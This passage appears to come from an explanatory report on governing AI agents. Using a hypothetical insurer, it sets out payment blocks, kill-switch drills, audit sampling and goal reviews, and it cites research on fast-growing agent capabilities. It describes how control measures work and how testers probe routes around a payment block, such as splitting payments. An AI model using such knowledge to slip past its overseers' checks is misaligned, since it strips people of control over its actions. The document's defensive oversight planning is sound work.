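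A single buyer can also suspend a requirement for all its suppliers at once. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) recounts how two memoranda, released on the same day, halted a rollout that had taken years to prepare. Contracting officers also have to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts. Companies that had prepared early lost some of the advantage they had paid for, and others may now wait longer before they spend money on the next deadline. So far, many companies seem to be continuing their preparations. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, though Redspin sells assessments and its respondents may be keener than most.

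## How can an organisation plan its own improvement in agent oversight?

An organisation can start by deciding which safeguards an agent must have before it does anything consequential, and remove permissions from agents that lack those safeguards. It can then set a target for each domain, write a few goals that someone else can check, and grant new permissions only once those goals are met. It shouldn't rely on an outside deadline to organise this work, because the deadline may be dropped, as the one for the Pentagon's contractors was four months before it was due.

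A plan for the imaginary insurer with 40 agents shows how the pieces fit together. It is an illustration with invented amounts and dates, and nobody has tested a plan like it. Its steps rest on very different support:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Require a few safeguards before anything else | Mostly judgement, though OpenAI's failed stop in September shows the danger of an untested safeguard |
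| Set a separate target for each domain | Judgement, plus the arithmetic by which an average hides a 1 |
| Adopt strong single practices early | One software site's success with inspections |
| Write goals with dates and tests | Anthropic's record, which the company graded itself |
| Audit live payments | Statistics, given assumed error rates |
| Review more than once a year | Measurements of AI capability, which bear on oversight only indirectly |

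### The floor

The insurer first has to define "consequential action". The term could cover any action that moves money, changes a customer's cover or tells a customer the insurer's decision, unless an employee checks it first. The ten claims agents take such actions, unlike the 30 drafting agents.

Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, a reference model for governing AI in large firms, proposes a minimum set of controls. It includes an inventory with business and technical owners, risk tiers, a list of permitted tools for each agent, approval steps and a way to interrupt an agent. Adapted to the insurer, the floor for any agent that takes consequential actions might be:

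- The register names a business owner and a technical owner for the agent.
- The agent has its own account and can reach only the tools on its list.
- The payment system blocks any payment above a set limit until a named person approves it, and caps what the agent can pay in a day without approval.
- Someone on every shift can suspend the agent without shutting down anything else, and has done so in a timed drill within the past three months.
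- A record links each payment to the claim and to whoever authorised it.
- The agent meets every legal duty that applies to it.

High scores elsewhere don't make up for a missing item. The insurer's payment system doesn't block unapproved payments, so the claims agents lose their permission to make payments. They can still prepare payments for employees to send. If the agents prepare 400 payments a day and each takes an employee three minutes to send, employees spend 20 hours a day on them, which gives managers a good reason to get the block working.

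A plan based on dates can easily delay minimum controls. Sure's roadmap assigns the first 30 days to the inventory, the next 30 to controls on the riskiest workflows, and the 30 after that to evidence records. It schedules approval gates and kill-switch procedures for days 90 to 180, although Sure's own minimum includes approval gates and a way to interrupt agents. A firm that followed only the dates could run agents for three months before it had a procedure for stopping them. Sure says AGL-1 is not an empirical benchmark, so the order of its phases is also a matter of judgement.

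### Targets that follow the damage

The insurer can set its targets by asking how much an agent could lose before anyone noticed. Suppose each claims agent makes 40 payments a day, the limit is 5,000 euros per payment, and monitoring catches a fault the next morning. One agent could lose 200,000 euros, and a fault shared by all ten could lose 2 million. Lowering the limit to 500 euros and capping each agent's unapproved payments at 10,000 euros a day would reduce the maximum loss across all ten to 100,000 euros. A drafting agent's mistake, by contrast, normally reaches an employee before it reaches a customer.

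| Domain | Rating now | Target for drafting agents | Target for claims agents | Work for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 3 | 4 | 4 | Measure how many agents the register misses |
| Permissions | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Approval | 1 (3 for drafting agents alone) | 3 | 3 | Build the block, then write one standard |
| Logging | 4 | 3 | 4 | None |
| Monitoring | 3 | 3 | 4 | Measure how many wrong payments staff catch |
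| Incident response | 4 | 3 | 4 | Keep up the drills |

The inventory target is the same for both groups because nobody knows what an unregistered agent can do until they find it. Meeting the approval target means rising two levels in a year, which is faster than Paulk and colleagues expected for software. But they were describing whole organisations, and here the organisation only has to extend this standard to ten more agents.

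### Three goals in full

| | Block large payments | Check that approvers read claims | Find unregistered agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | The payment system enforces the 500-euro limit and the daily cap | One approval standard covers all claims agents, and approvers catch most wrong payments | The security team can find agents missing from the register |
| **Owner** | Head of payments | Head of claims | Head of IT security |
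| **Date or trigger** | 31 March 2027 | Before any agent pays more than 500 euros without approval, and by 30 September 2027 in any case | 30 June 2027, then every quarter |
| **Test** | Testers from another team try every route an agent could use, including splitting one payment into several, and every attempt fails | Auditors mix 60 wrong claims into a month's ordinary work, and approvers catch at least 54 | Auditors secretly start five harmless agents, and the team finds all five within two weeks |
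| **Evidence** | The system's record of the attempts, and its live settings | The auditors' list of planted claims beside the approvers' decisions | The auditors' list beside the dated search results |

When the head of payments meets the first goal, the claims agents that meet the rest of the floor can pay small claims again. Until then, employees send the payments, so a delay takes up more staff time but doesn't expose the insurer to unchecked agents.

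The pass mark for approvers separates good checking from poor fairly well. Approvers who catch 95% of wrong claims would pass about 97% of the time, while those who catch 80% would pass about 3%. If an approver accepts a planted claim, the auditors have to cancel it before it is paid.

The search for unregistered agents is a weaker test, because a team that usually misses a third of such agents would still find all five about 13% of the time. The insurer shouldn't read much into one good result.

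### Reviewing the plan and withdrawing permissions

The insurer could audit payments every month, run drills and review its goals every quarter, and rate its domains once a year. The monthly audit matters most, because it counts errors in live work.

Telukunta and colleagues calculate an error budget as (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions. If the insurer makes 8,000 agent payments a month and tolerates ten wrong ones, its target success rate is 99.875%. Checking whether it meets that target takes a large sample. If wrong payments quadrupled to 40 a month, an auditor who examined 200 random payments each month would find no wrong payments in 37% of months. With 600 payments, that falls to 5%.

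The insurer could therefore examine 600 payments a month and cut the limit on payments made without approval from 500 to 100 euros whenever it finds three or more wrong ones. At the tolerated error rate, chance alone would trigger the cut about once every two years. If errors quadrupled, the probability of a cut would be 58% in the first month and 82% within two months.

An agent should lose its permission to make payments, without waiting for an audit, if a payment gets past the block, if staff fail to suspend the agent in a drill, or if someone changes its model without repeating the tests. The head of claims wants the agents working, so someone else should decide when to restore the permission.

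A similar rule can govern changes to the goals. The owner proposes a change, and the insurer's risk committee decides and records in the minutes whether the goal was a mistake or the staff didn't do the work. When Anthropic retired its alignment goal, outsiders couldn't tell to what extent each reason applied. The insurer keeps the original date on the list beside the new one and also delays any permission that depends on the goal.

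### Agents may improve faster than the insurer

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. The usual figure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, which means eightfold growth in a year. If the insurer moves up one level a year, the length of the tasks its agents can complete could grow eightfold between one rating and the next, but only about 1.7 times between quarterly reviews.

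The growth rate is uncertain but fast across the estimated range. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data as of October, puts the doubling time at 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, which implies growth of five to eleven times a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

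The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and it now warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

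METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, models did worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

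Real work seems even harder for agents than benchmark tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam is arguing a case, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports that six models tried real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

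Agents are still improving at real work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the type of task, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that forecast. The insurer would be unwise to plan on a slowdown.

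Even a perfect measure of task length would be only a rough proxy for how much oversight the insurer needs. An employee might settle a household claim in 20 minutes, and a wrong payment on that claim is no larger if the model can also do a week's work. The longer horizon matters because managers may start giving agents bigger jobs, such as a disputed claim that lasts for weeks. METR's figures also describe tasks that models complete successfully 50% or 80% of the time. Metavert considers the 80% figure more useful for deciding what an agent can do without review, but the insurer's target is 99.875%. METR says that measuring even a 99% figure would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

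The amount of work agents do may be a better guide. iXBT reports that agents at OpenAI now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from half of one. The number of agents also matters. Telukunta and colleagues warn that when agents are easy to deploy, interactions grow faster than a fixed oversight team can handle. Doubling the number of agents from 40 to 80 raises the number of possible pairs from 780 to 3,160, although most pairs may never interact. The insurer should track its payments, its agents and the money they can access, and use task length mainly as a warning of what managers will want to delegate next.

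### Dates and triggers

Setting a date helps get work into a budget, and anyone can see when the date has passed. But a fixed date can come too late if the agents' work changes first. If the insurer planned to test its approvers in September and the claims department raised the payment limit in May, the agents would make larger payments for four months without that safeguard.

A trigger tied to a permission avoids this, because the permission has to wait. But the trigger can fail if nobody notices the event that should set it off. A supplier might replace the model behind a claims agent without saying so, or a manager might call a new kind of payment an extension of an old one. The event may also never happen. If nobody ever asked to raise the 500-euro limit, nobody would have to test the approvers, even though they already decide on every payment above it, so the second goal has a date as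 well.

Triggers based on outside measures of capability are weaker. The insurer could promise to review its oversight when METR's figure passes 40 hours, but METR can't yet measure that length reliably, takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and skips some releases. The insurer can more easily detect a change of model inside one of its own agents. The payment system could refuse instructions from any version that testers haven't approved, provided the supplier identifies its versions accurately.

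### What the plan costs

Suppose 40 of the 400 daily payments exceed 500 euros and an approver needs five minutes for each. Approval then takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, or about 67 hours in a month of 20 working days. The monthly audit takes another 100 hours at ten minutes a payment.

Slower deployment also costs money. If agents could pay claims of up to 5,000 euros without approval, the insurer would save most of those 67 hours. Waiting six months would cost about 400 hours of work, or 20,000 euros at 50 euros an hour. The delay would save more than it costs if it prevented more than four wrong payments of 5,000 euros, leaving aside the customers who wait longer for their money.

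A stricter limit can make oversight worse. If a manager lowered the limit to 100 euros and 240 payments a day needed approval, the same approvers would have 50 seconds for each, and many would probably stop reading. Telukunta and colleagues recommend requiring approval only for high-consequence actions, although they don't measure how quickly approvers stop reading. The insurer can measure this with its planted claims. Its withdrawal rule lowers the limit to 100 euros after a bad audit, so the insurer also needs to have extra approvers on call or accept paying some claims late.

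Telukunta and colleagues would count the hours people spend on manual oversight and set targets for reducing them. The count is useful, but a target for fewer hours also rewards staff who skip checks. The insurer should accept a reduction in hours only if approvers still catch the planted claims.

### Could the insurer skip the ladder?

The insurer could reasonably buy a payment block, a daily cap, separate accounts and an off switch, and ignore maturity levels. These controls work whatever AI model the agents use, and the insurer might install them in months, while moving up a level can take a year or two. The evidence for levels is too weak to rule out this approach. For example, Bull HN's code inspections saved money while the site was still at level 1. For a firm with one or two agents, a few strong controls and someone to look after them are probably enough.

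Strong controls weaken, however, if nobody maintains them. Someone might raise the cap during a busy week and forget to lower it, or a new claims system might open a route around the block. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, and a second switch wouldn't have cleared up the staff's confusion about whether to step in. Sure adds that without shared controls, each team has to work out approval and logging for itself, which becomes expensive with 40 agents.

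This reply justifies some mid-level practices, such as a named owner, a common standard and regular tests, for the controls that prevent agents from causing serious losses. It isn't a reason to raise the maturity level in every domain. If a year of audits finds few wrong payments and the drills go well, the insurer can put off the higher levels until managers want to give the agents riskier work.
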